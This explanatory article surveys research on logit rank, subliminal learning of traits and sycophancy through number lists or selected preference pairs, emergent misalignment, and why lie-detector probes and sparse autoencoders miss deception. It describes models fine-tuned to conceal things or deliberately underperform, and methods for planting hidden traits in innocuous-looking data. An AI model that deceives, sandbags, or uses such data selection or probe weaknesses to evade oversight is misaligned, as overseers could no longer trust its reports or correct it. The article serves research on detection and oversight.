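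However, 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the power law held exactly for a matrix of unlimited size, a rank-8,600 approximation would capture only half of the sum of its squared entries, and capturing 90% would take a rank of about 40 trillion. The rank is therefore low only relative to the astronomical number of possible prompts. In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same three researchers found that the average error per logit in a 1-billion-parameter model fell only as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. They also proved that an algorithm can efficiently learn a copy of any model with low enough logit rank by querying its logits, but the proof requires the error to fall much faster than it did in that model.

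### Rebuilding one prompt's responses from others

In a low-rank matrix, most rows are weighted sums of a limited set of other rows. Suppose one prompt gives three columns the logits (2, 0, 1), another gives them (0, 2, 1), and a third gives them (1, 1, 1). The third row is half the first plus half the second. If the same weights hold in all other columns, we can predict how the model would continue the third prompt, token by token, from the first two rows. The prompts don't need similar meanings, because the weights only describe how their logits relate.

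In experiments, such weights largely carry over to new columns. Golowich and colleagues replaced the continuations with random shuffles of their tokens and found that many of the relationships between prompts still held. Many also held in different models.

They then approximated the model's responses to 50 fragments of Wikipedia text by combining its responses to other fragments. Over 15 generated tokens, the combination matched the model's own predictions better than an earlier training checkpoint did, and better than the same model with a shortened context. Weights based only on the first next token predicted that token well but later ones much worse, so the output layer alone does not explain the regularity. Combining responses to unrelated or even meaningless prompts also worked, though less accurately. The researchers had a large advantage because they used the model's responses to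 each target fragment to find the weights. The results imply that safety measures that screen prompts one at a time may not fully control what a model can be made to produce.

### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

*Subliminal learning* is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that appears unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

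1. A *teacher* model receives a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and continues short lists of numbers.
2. Software discards every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
3. A *student*, which starts as a copy of the same base model, is fine-tuned on the remaining lists without the instruction.
4. Researchers ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names owls more often than before.

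The student may also mention the animal in answers to everyday questions. More serious traits, including misaligned behavior, can spread in the same way. This matters in practice because developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and filtering that text for unwanted content would not catch a signal in ordinary numbers.

Cloud and colleagues gave a partial explanation that does not involve rank. According to their theory, if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. The theory does not predict how large the effect is or which part of the network carries it.

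### Three overlapping output vectors

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed *token entanglement* as the mechanism. Two tokens are entangled if raising the logit of one also raises the logit of the other, because their rows in the output layer overlap. A model of width 2 with three tokens shows the idea. The instruction to love owls moves the final vector from (0, 5) to (1, 5), in the direction of the row for "owl":

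| Token | Output row | Logit and probability before | Logit and probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "owl" | (1, 0) | 0 (1%) | 1 (2%) |
| "087" | (0.6, 0.8) | 4 (50%) | 4.6 (75%) |
| "412" | (−0.6, 0.8) | 4 (50%) | 3.4 (23%) |

The teacher now writes "087" about three times as often as "412". With these rows, a student that starts at (0, 5) and trains on these numbers can reproduce that ratio only by increasing the first entry of its final vector by 1, which also raises the logit of "owl" by 1. Training discourages "owl" in number lists, but the student can achieve that by increasing the second entry and leaving the first unchanged. If the same shift is present when someone asks about animals, "owl" becomes more likely relative to every animal whose row doesn't overlap with it.

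That last condition leaves a large gap in the explanation. Overlapping rows link two tokens at the same position, but the student learns about numbers in one context and generates text about animals in another. The explanation therefore requires the layers below the output to produce a similar shift in both contexts.

Zur and colleagues tested the link with prompts instead of training. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 087 moved "owl" from a probability of 1% into the five most likely answers for its favorite animal, and the number 23 raised "cat" from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals. In the original study's training data, the numbers linked to an animal also appeared more often in that animal's lists than in others. Each shift is small but becomes noticeable across about 30,000 sampled numbers. Excluding the teacher's least likely tokens lowered the success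 rate of subliminal learning from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely numbers seem to account for part of the effect.

Readers of the post objected that none of this measures whether the rows for "owl" and "087" overlap. They also pointed out that a vocabulary much larger than the width doesn't force any particular pair of rows to overlap noticeably. Random rows at this model's width of 3,584 typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a strong link would have to come from how training arranged the rows. In the original study, rearranging the numbers within each list greatly reduced transfer even though every number occurred as often as before, so individual number frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

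### Editing one row of the output layer

The best evidence that overlapping rows can transmit a preference comes from Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. Madl trained a teacher to favor one word, such as "seven", and then trained a student to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities on random text. The student's loss excluded "seven", so the student never received a direct signal about it. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability of "seven" on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.007% to around 50%.

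Madl then changed the output rows, the training signal or the parts of the student that could learn:

| Change | Probability of the hidden word |
|---|---|
| None | about 50% |
| Remove the overlap between its row and its nearest neighbors' rows | below 0.1% |
| Remove its overlap with the same number of random directions | about 50% |
| Also leave the 5, 20 or 100 nearest neighbors out of the loss | 33%, 21%, 3% |
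| Leave out equally many random tokens of similar frequency | 49% |
| Keep the output layer fixed during training | 54% |

Editing the row also shortens it, which by itself could make the model less likely to choose the word. Leaving the neighbors out of the loss keeps the row unchanged, and this also stopped most of the transfer. Together, the two interventions show that overlap with neighboring rows caused the effect in this setup. The result with a fixed output layer shows that the learning happened in the layers below, and that the existing rows turned what those layers learned into a preference for the hidden word.

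Madl attributes the overlap to the softmax bottleneck, but this seems doubtful. The nearest neighbors of "seven" were "eight", "nine" and "six". Like "king" and "queen", these words have similar rows because they occur in similar contexts, and this could happen even in a model with as many dimensions as tokens. If a shortage of dimensions were responsible, the effect should weaken in wider models with the same vocabulary. But the hidden word still reached 54% in Pythia-6.9B, which is four times as wide as Pythia-410M.

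The setup also differs from the owl experiment, in which the teacher's lists contain only numbers. Here, the student's training included the teacher's raised probabilities for closely related words. Madl came closer to the owl experiment with teachers that preferred a particular digit and students that trained on number lists without it. The digit's probability rose from 0.015% to 1.7%, and removing its overlap with neighboring rows eliminated the increase. But most of a digit's neighbors are other numbers, so this does not establish that training on "087" can raise the probability of "owl" through overlap. Madl does not think overlap is the main way number lists transmit preferences.

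*Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts, transferred differently. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect when the loss excluded the words that signal agreement or correction. That transfer depended mainly on the layers below the output, and four auditing methods failed to detect it.

### The same rows in different contexts

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that a student's new preference depends heavily on the instructions at the start of a conversation, which would not be expected if overlapping output rows were enough to explain the transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, under a system prompt that described the student as ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about its favorite animal with the same system prompt, 13.0% with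 no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt.

The output rows were the same in all three tests, so the difference must come from the layers below. In students trained with Qwen's usual prompt, Nief and colleagues applied the fine-tuned changes at only some token positions. Applying them only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, and applying them everywhere else produced very little. Much of the effect came from early feed-forward layers. Training seems to have tied the preference to words present in every example, which explains why the preference can vanish when those words change.

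Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), also trace the effect to specific positions and early layers. In their experiments, transfer came mostly from *divergence tokens*, the about 5–18% of tokens where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. It did not require general entanglement between tokens. Changing a single early layer was enough to transfer a preference, while paraphrasing the prompts mostly suppressed transfer.

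*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested whether similar rows explain the prompting results of Zur and colleagues, using 18 animals and 1,110 numbers in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The correlation between row similarity and a number's effect on an animal's score averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, so similarity accounts for only about 4% and 1% of the variation. The behavioral link between numbers and animals showed no clear change with model size.

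Velmurugan also tested at which layer a number begins to control the answer, by copying the residual-stream vector at the last position from one number prompt into another. On a scale where 1 means that the answer follows the copied vector completely, the value halfway through the layers was 0.04 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. In the larger model, the middle layers have therefore largely determined the number's influence on the answer, well before the output rows are applied. These results weaken the case for overlapping rows as an explanation of the prompting effect, but they do not show how a student acquires a preference, because the experiment involved no training.

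### Why limiting the student makes it learn the preference

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They fine-tuned their students with LoRA adapters, whose rank limits how many directions each weight matrix can change in. This rank is separate from the rank of the output layer. Transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights directly.

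Feng and colleagues showed in November 2026 that this conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need a much higher one in this setup. When Feng and colleagues chose a rate separately for each rank, the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared, and the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning and every rank they tested transferred the preference strongly.

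Low rank was one of several constraints that helped students acquire the preference. Students at rank 256 barely acquired it from 10,000 lists, but penalizing large weight changes made them acquire it about as strongly as students at rank 8. Adding more distinct lists also helped, much more than repeating the same ones. High-rank students that had seen 10,000 lists 40 times still had a weaker preference than students that had seen 25,800 lists twice.

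Feng and colleagues hypothesize that these constraints favor simple solutions. A student can fit the lists by memorizing each one, or by making a single change that has roughly the effect of the teacher's instruction. Memorizing gets harder when the student can change less or has more lists to fit, while the single change works for all of them. They expect that more complicated traits may need higher ranks. Low rank does not seem to be required, however, because full fine-tuning on large datasets transferred the preference without producing weight changes of low effective rank.

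For each condition, they chose the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer while the student still wrote coherent text. The percentages therefore indicate how strong the effect can get, and a developer who chose the rate for other reasons might see a weaker effect. Auditing a dataset is difficult in practice because the same lists can be nearly harmless under one training setup and change a model's preferences under another.

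### How ordinary preference data can carry sycophancy

The extended logit matrix comes back in an explanation that does not depend on number lists or individual output rows. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, assume that a model's log-probabilities have the approximate form

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here s is a system prompt, p a user's prompt and r a response. The vector φ(s) describes how the system prompt steers the model, ψ(p, r) describes the exchange, and the dot stands for their dot product. Equivalently, a matrix with system prompts as rows and exchanges as columns has low rank. The suggested vector length is around 10,000 entries.

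Under this assumption, an instruction s changes the log-probability of a response by (φ(s) − φ(∅)) · ψ(p, r), where ∅ means no system prompt. In lecture notes on the same work, Syla and Li (2026) apply this to fine-tuning. They assume that training mainly moves φ(∅), the model's default state, and leaves the ψ vectors almost unchanged. Training then pushes the default state toward the sum of the ψ vectors in the dataset. If that sum points in the direction of φ(s) − φ(∅), the model starts to behave as if it had received the instruction s.

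Each example's contribution can be tiny. Suppose each of 10,000 examples contributes 0.05 in the direction of the trait, and plus or minus 1 at random in an unrelated direction. The contributions toward the trait add up to 500, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave a total of about 100. Reading the examples one at a time would reveal little, because each is mostly unrelated to the trait.

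In the owl experiment, the instruction itself creates this bias. Number lists that a teacher writes under an instruction have, on average, at least as high a log-probability with the instruction as without it, because the average difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

*Preference data* consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better, and developers use it to train assistants. Here the bias comes from which pairs end up in the dataset. *Logit-linear selection*, the method of Aden-Ali and colleagues, scores each pair by how much an instruction strengthens a model's preference for the better response r⁺ over the worse one r⁻:

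score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Suppose the instruction is to agree with the user's opinions, and a pair consists of two answers to a question about gardening. Without the instruction, the log-probabilities are −40.0 for the better answer and −42.0 for the worse one. With it, they are −39.7 and −41.9. The gap grows from 2.0 to 2.2, so the score is 0.2, even though neither answer needs to contain flattery. When a student is trained on a dataset of many such pairs, each pair pushes it slightly toward agreeing with the user.

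Aden-Ali and colleagues report that students trained on subsets of ordinary preference datasets acquired a favorite animal, answered in a language that did not occur in the data, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) provides the clearest case of sycophancy. It applied the same kind of selection to Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset. The selected pairs made students sycophantic, even when the students were different models from the one that had scored the pairs. The log-linear account explains this transfer between models by assuming that they have similar ψ vectors, so an exchange that leans toward sycophancy in one model would lean the same way in another.

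A simpler explanation is that the selected responses are slightly more agreeable in ways that any model can learn from. Feng and colleagues describe a related case in which a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary questions and software removes every answer that mentions the subject. The remaining answers also affected different models, and later investigations found faint traces of the preference in the wording, which people and AI judges could often identify. Similar traces could contribute to the transfer of sycophancy, but they would hardly explain why a model trained on English text starts answering in Spanish.

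Hu and colleagues also developed a way to detect hidden traits by searching for a system prompt that makes an untrained model reproduce the dataset as well as possible. On number lists from teachers with a favorite animal, the search found prompts that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also succeeded with some datasets that had no effect on the student. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained those students, for example by updating only the embedding, some acquired the preference. The data had therefore contained the information, and whether a student picked it up depended on the training.

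### Low rank or shared structure

These effects depend on different properties of the models involved:

| Effect | Is low rank necessary? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting responses to one prompt from responses to others | Yes, approximately, in the extended logit matrix | Relationships between prompts that hold for new continuations |
| A preference for "seven" passing through "eight" | No | Similar output rows for related words |
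| A preference for owls passing through number lists | No | Usually the same base model, plus enough data or constraints on training |
| Sycophancy passing through selected preference pairs | Not established | Similar effects of the same examples on different models |

Only the first effect follows directly from low rank, and it concerns the matrix across prompts, whose rank is not determined by the output layer's width. Low rank simplifies the argument in the log-linear account, but the selection method uses a model's exact log-probabilities and would work the same way at a higher rank. No experiment has changed the rank of this matrix to test how this affects transfer.

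Transfer does not always require a shared base model. Feng and colleagues found that number lists weakly transferred preferences between different base models. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) studied small networks for recognizing handwritten digits and found that teacher and student did not need closely matched starting weights, as long as their output layers were compatible. The two networks may therefore only need to share a way of turning internal states into outputs, which they could have at any width.

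Researchers could directly test whether a shortage of dimensions in the output layer causes the transfer by using the models that Godey and Artzi trained with output ranks from 32 to 4,096. They could give a copy of each model a hidden preference for one word, as Madl did, and measure how much of the preference passes to a second copy. If the shortage is the cause, the transfer should be strongest at rank 32 and weaken as the rank increases. If the similarity of related words is enough to cause the transfer, it should persist at rank 4,096.

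## Reading truthfulness from overlapping features

Limited width could make a model less honest if training that strengthens one feature also strengthens a harmful feature with an overlapping direction, but the evidence for this is only indirect. Limited width could also make dishonesty harder to detect, because a probe that reads one feature picks up others. This must happen to some extent, but the best-understood failures of lie detectors have other causes.

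### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

*Emergent misalignment* is the spread of harmful behavior from a narrow training task to unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Minegishi and colleagues that links misalignment from fine-tuning to overlapping features. The study proposes that fine-tuning that strengthens one feature also strengthens every feature whose direction overlaps with it. If "insecure code" and "toxic" had a cosine similarity of 0.3, raising the first by 1 would raise the reading of the second by 0.3. Data that cause misalignment should therefore involve features closer to harmful ones than other data do. Measurements in three Gemma-2 models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b fit this prediction.

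Minegishi and colleagues also tried a remedy on Gemma-2 2B. They started with a mixture of secure and insecure code and removed the half of the examples closest to toxic features, which reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. Removing the same number of examples at random helped less, but letting a language model choose which examples to remove worked about as well as choosing them by their features.

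This experiment changed the training data but not the model's width. Examples close to toxic features may simply have more harmful content, which would explain why a language model could filter them equally well. The overlap also does not require a shortage of dimensions, because related features can have similar directions at any width, as the output rows for "seven" and "eight" do. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also studies how misalignment spreads in terms of similarity between the base model's representations.

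Other explanations don't require superposition. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* traces the behavior to features for "misaligned personas", including a toxic one. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a generally misaligned solution is more stable and efficient than one confined to the training task. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found that different narrow tasks change the weights in similar directions. The effect can also be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the responses.

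None of these studies varied a model's width while keeping its training the same, so the idea that limited width makes models less honest remains a hypothesis.

### Finding a direction for truth

To find a truthfulness direction, Du and colleagues gave models simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", preceded by four labeled examples, and had them answer TRUE or FALSE. They recorded the residual-stream vector h at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones:

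t = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements)

The probe scores a new vector by taking its dot product with the direction t. This direction was built from five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. Its accuracy ranged from 77% to 97% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the instruction-tuned version, the same direction was 81–99% accurate, always within four percentage points of the accuracy of a direction computed from that version.

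Adding or subtracting the truthfulness direction pushed the tuned model's answers toward TRUE or FALSE, so the direction affects the answers as well as correlating with them. The base model's direction worked about as well as the tuned model's own. Post-training changed the refusal direction much more. Removing the tuned model's own refusal direction reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's reduced them only to 95%.

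This stability is useful for oversight because developers could build a truth probe before post-training and still use it afterwards. But in these tests the model judged statements that someone else had written, while a lie detector has to work when the model itself asserts something it would normally reject.

### When familiarity looks like truth

Suppose a model of width 2 stores truth along the direction (1, 0), with a value of 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. It stores the familiarity of the topic along (0.6, 0.8), with a value of 4 for familiar topics and 0 for unfamiliar ones. A probe that reads along the truth direction also picks up 0.6 times the familiarity:

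| Statement | Stored vector | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, familiar | (3.4, 3.2) | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| True, unfamiliar | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| False, familiar | (1.4, 3.2) | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| False, unfamiliar | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | −0.8 |

An overseer who flags every score below 0 misses the familiar falsehood. A threshold of 2 catches it but also flags the unfamiliar truth. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because the familiar falsehood scores higher than the unfamiliar truth.

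The last column shows a better probe, whose direction is at right angles to familiarity. Logistic regression, which fits a boundary between the two classes, would find this direction from these four examples, while the difference of means would give (2, 0) and make the same error as before. With more features than dimensions, no probe can be at right angles to all the other features, so some interference remains.

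Badly chosen training data cause a different problem. If every true training statement is familiar and every false one unfamiliar, the difference of means is (4.4, 3.2), and a probe along that direction responds more strongly to a unit of familiarity than to a unit of truth. Extra dimensions would not help, because even if familiarity had its own direction at right angles to truth, (0, 1), the difference would be (2, 4), and the probe would still rate familiar falsehoods above unfamiliar truths.

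Real scores vary continuously, so choosing a threshold means trading missed lies against false alarms. Suppose a detector's scores for honest answers follow a normal curve and that lies score three standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. A threshold that flags 1% of honest answers then catches 75% of lies. If interference added enough noise to reduce the gap to two standard deviations, the detector would catch only 37% of lies at the same false-alarm rate. If a new topic instead raised every score by one standard deviation, the old threshold would flag 9% of honest answers instead of 1%.

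False alarms matter most when lies are rare. If 10 of 10,000 answers are lies, the detector that catches 75% of lies would also flag about 100 honest answers, so only about 7% of the answers it flags would be lies.

### Probes that read obedience instead of truth

Confounded training data seem to explain many failures in practice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant. The dataset has 8,916 responses.

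The tests covered eight existing probes and a new one. In the easiest test, each answer came after the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by responding to the prompt. In a harder test, both answers came after the character's prompt. In a third, only the false answer complied with a formatting instruction, such as putting the result in square brackets.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B as *AUROC*, the measure used for the N-back probe. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen truthful answer gets a higher truth score than a randomly chosen lie (0.5 is chance).

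| Main training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Only the lie obeys the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt's information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
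| Statements plus orders to answer wrongly (the new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first four probes almost always rated a lie that followed instructions as more truthful than a true answer that disobeyed them. Their training data had not separated honesty from following instructions. The new probe is also linear and reads a single layer. It differs from the probe in the first row mainly in its additional training examples, which include questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer.

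Better examples therefore fixed most of the problem without any change to the model. The truth of these answers was already linearly readable, and since the new probe scored 0.98, interference is unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

The perfect score in the last column is less impressive because von Klinski and colleagues designed the new training data to remove that confusion, and other confusions may remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar tests, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

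Some false alarms come from disagreement about what the probe should detect. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes misalignment in human terms, tested published deception probes on sarcasm, rehearsed lines and translations of deceptive sentences. The probes often flagged these harmless texts. A sarcastic falsehood should trigger a truth probe but not a deception probe, and simple true and false statements can't train a probe to distinguish falsehood from deception.

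### Lies without an instruction to lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers then fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to conceal something, such as an assumption about the user's gender or that they were deliberately doing poorly at mathematics. They kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that its answer was false.

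Three of the detectors did much worse on these 13 fine-tuned models. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.50:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
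| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe did poorly partly because of its threshold. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but its threshold had been chosen to flag 1% of ordinary answers and did not suit the new ones. A rough calculation, assuming normal score distributions of equal width, suggests that the best threshold would raise its balanced accuracy from 0.52 to about 0.68, still far below its result on prompted lies.

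Errors in setting a probe's threshold can also distort published results. Cooney and colleagues repeated Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 study of strategic deception, in which a probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. After they corrected an error in how the released code set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

A more basic difficulty is knowing which statements to label as lies. If developers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to represent this as true, or it may just learn to produce the sentence. Neither case involves a lie. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained to conceal things, and found little evidence that most of them represented the opposite of what they said. Poor results on such models may therefore be weak evidence about how well the detectors work. There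 is better evidence that Cooney and colleagues' own models contradict what they represent as true, but the selection favored the fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, which reached 0.82 on the trained lies.

Even with good labels, a probe can score well overall and still detect some kinds of deception poorly. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a probe had an overall AUROC of 0.94 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 in Llama 3.3 70B. It scored 0.90 to 1.00 on deception that the prompt had requested, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on deception that arose without an instruction. Detection of this spontaneous deception was better in the larger model in only one of the two training conditions.

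### More than one direction for deception

A single probe can also fail because it uses one direction when the property has several. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments, then removed each direction they found and searched for another. They found about 20 informative directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

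These counts don't show that deception itself has 100 dimensions, because a deceptive argument may also differ from an honest one in tone, vocabulary and choice of evidence, and each difference could produce its own direction. A monitor that relies on one direction could still miss deception that appears mainly along the others.

Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for models above 7 billion and over 90% for their reasoning versions. Less interference in wider models could partly explain both this trend and the improvement with capability that Cooney and colleagues saw. Larger models may also better represent the difference between honest and deceptive arguments. The improvement in reasoning versions favors this second explanation, since fine-tuning a model for reasoning doesn't normally make it wider.

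Sycophancy seems to vary in a similar way. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed forms of it in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the form 57.8% of the time, while the internal vectors were perfectly separable from layer 14 onward. Perfect separation is convincing only if it holds on new examples, because a linear boundary in thousands of dimensions can separate almost any labeling of so few points. If the forms do differ internally, a probe trained on one could miss another even when no directions overlap.

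### Searching for features without labels

Probes need labeled examples of the property they are meant to detect. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead tries to find a model's features without labels. It is a small network that approximates each residual-stream vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

1. An encoder computes one number, called a *latent*, for each direction in the dictionary: z = f(W_enc·x + b). Most of these numbers are zero.
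2. A decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its latent: x̂ = W_dec·z + c.
3. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ while keeping few latents active, either with a penalty on their size or with a direct limit on their number.

A dictionary for Gemma-2 2B might contain 73,728 directions, 32 for each dimension of the residual stream. Ideally one latent would be active exactly when the model is deceiving someone, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that latents match the model's features.

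One failure is *splitting*, in which several latents share one feature. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data had only two underlying features, yet a dictionary with 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two.

In *absorption*, a general latent is inactive exactly where a more specific one is active. Suppose one latent represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short". When the word appears, both should be active at strength 1, for a total sparsity penalty of 2. If the direction for "short" also includes the direction for "starts with S", the "short" latent can reconstruct the vector alone, with a penalty of 1. In Gemma-2 2B, researchers found that the latent for words starting with S stayed inactive on "short". A latent for deception could similarly miss a common type of deception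 that has its own latent. The mathematical example works even if the two features are at right angles, so the sparsity penalty can cause absorption without any superposition in the model.

SAEs also leave part of each vector unexplained. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer, but a component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its effect on behavior. Shi and colleagues describe another experiment that isolated a component with only 6–7% of the variance in vectors for particular concepts. Replacing it with the same component from another concept put that other concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the rest of the vector did so in 5%. An SAE could therefore reconstruct most of a vector and still omit the part an overseer needs.

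### Nearly random directions with good scores

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four SAE designs on synthetic vectors with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. The features were therefore recoverable in that case despite superposition, so the other three designs failed because of how they were trained.

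The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2 2B with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored nearly as well on three standard tests:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a latent's activity from a description in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
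| Detecting a concept with a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction still let directions rotate by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was initially at right angles. This is a large change, since random directions in this space typically have a similarity of 0.02. With completely fixed directions, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, but a single latent could still detect concepts about as well as in an ordinary SAE. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Good scores on these tests therefore don't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

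An ordinary probe is usually the better choice for a property that developers can label. In a comparison that Shi and colleagues review, logistic regression outperformed SAE-based probes on average, including when data were scarce, badly labeled or different from the training data. SAEs are more useful when developers don't know what to look for. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used them to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and found the toxic persona feature without labeled examples.
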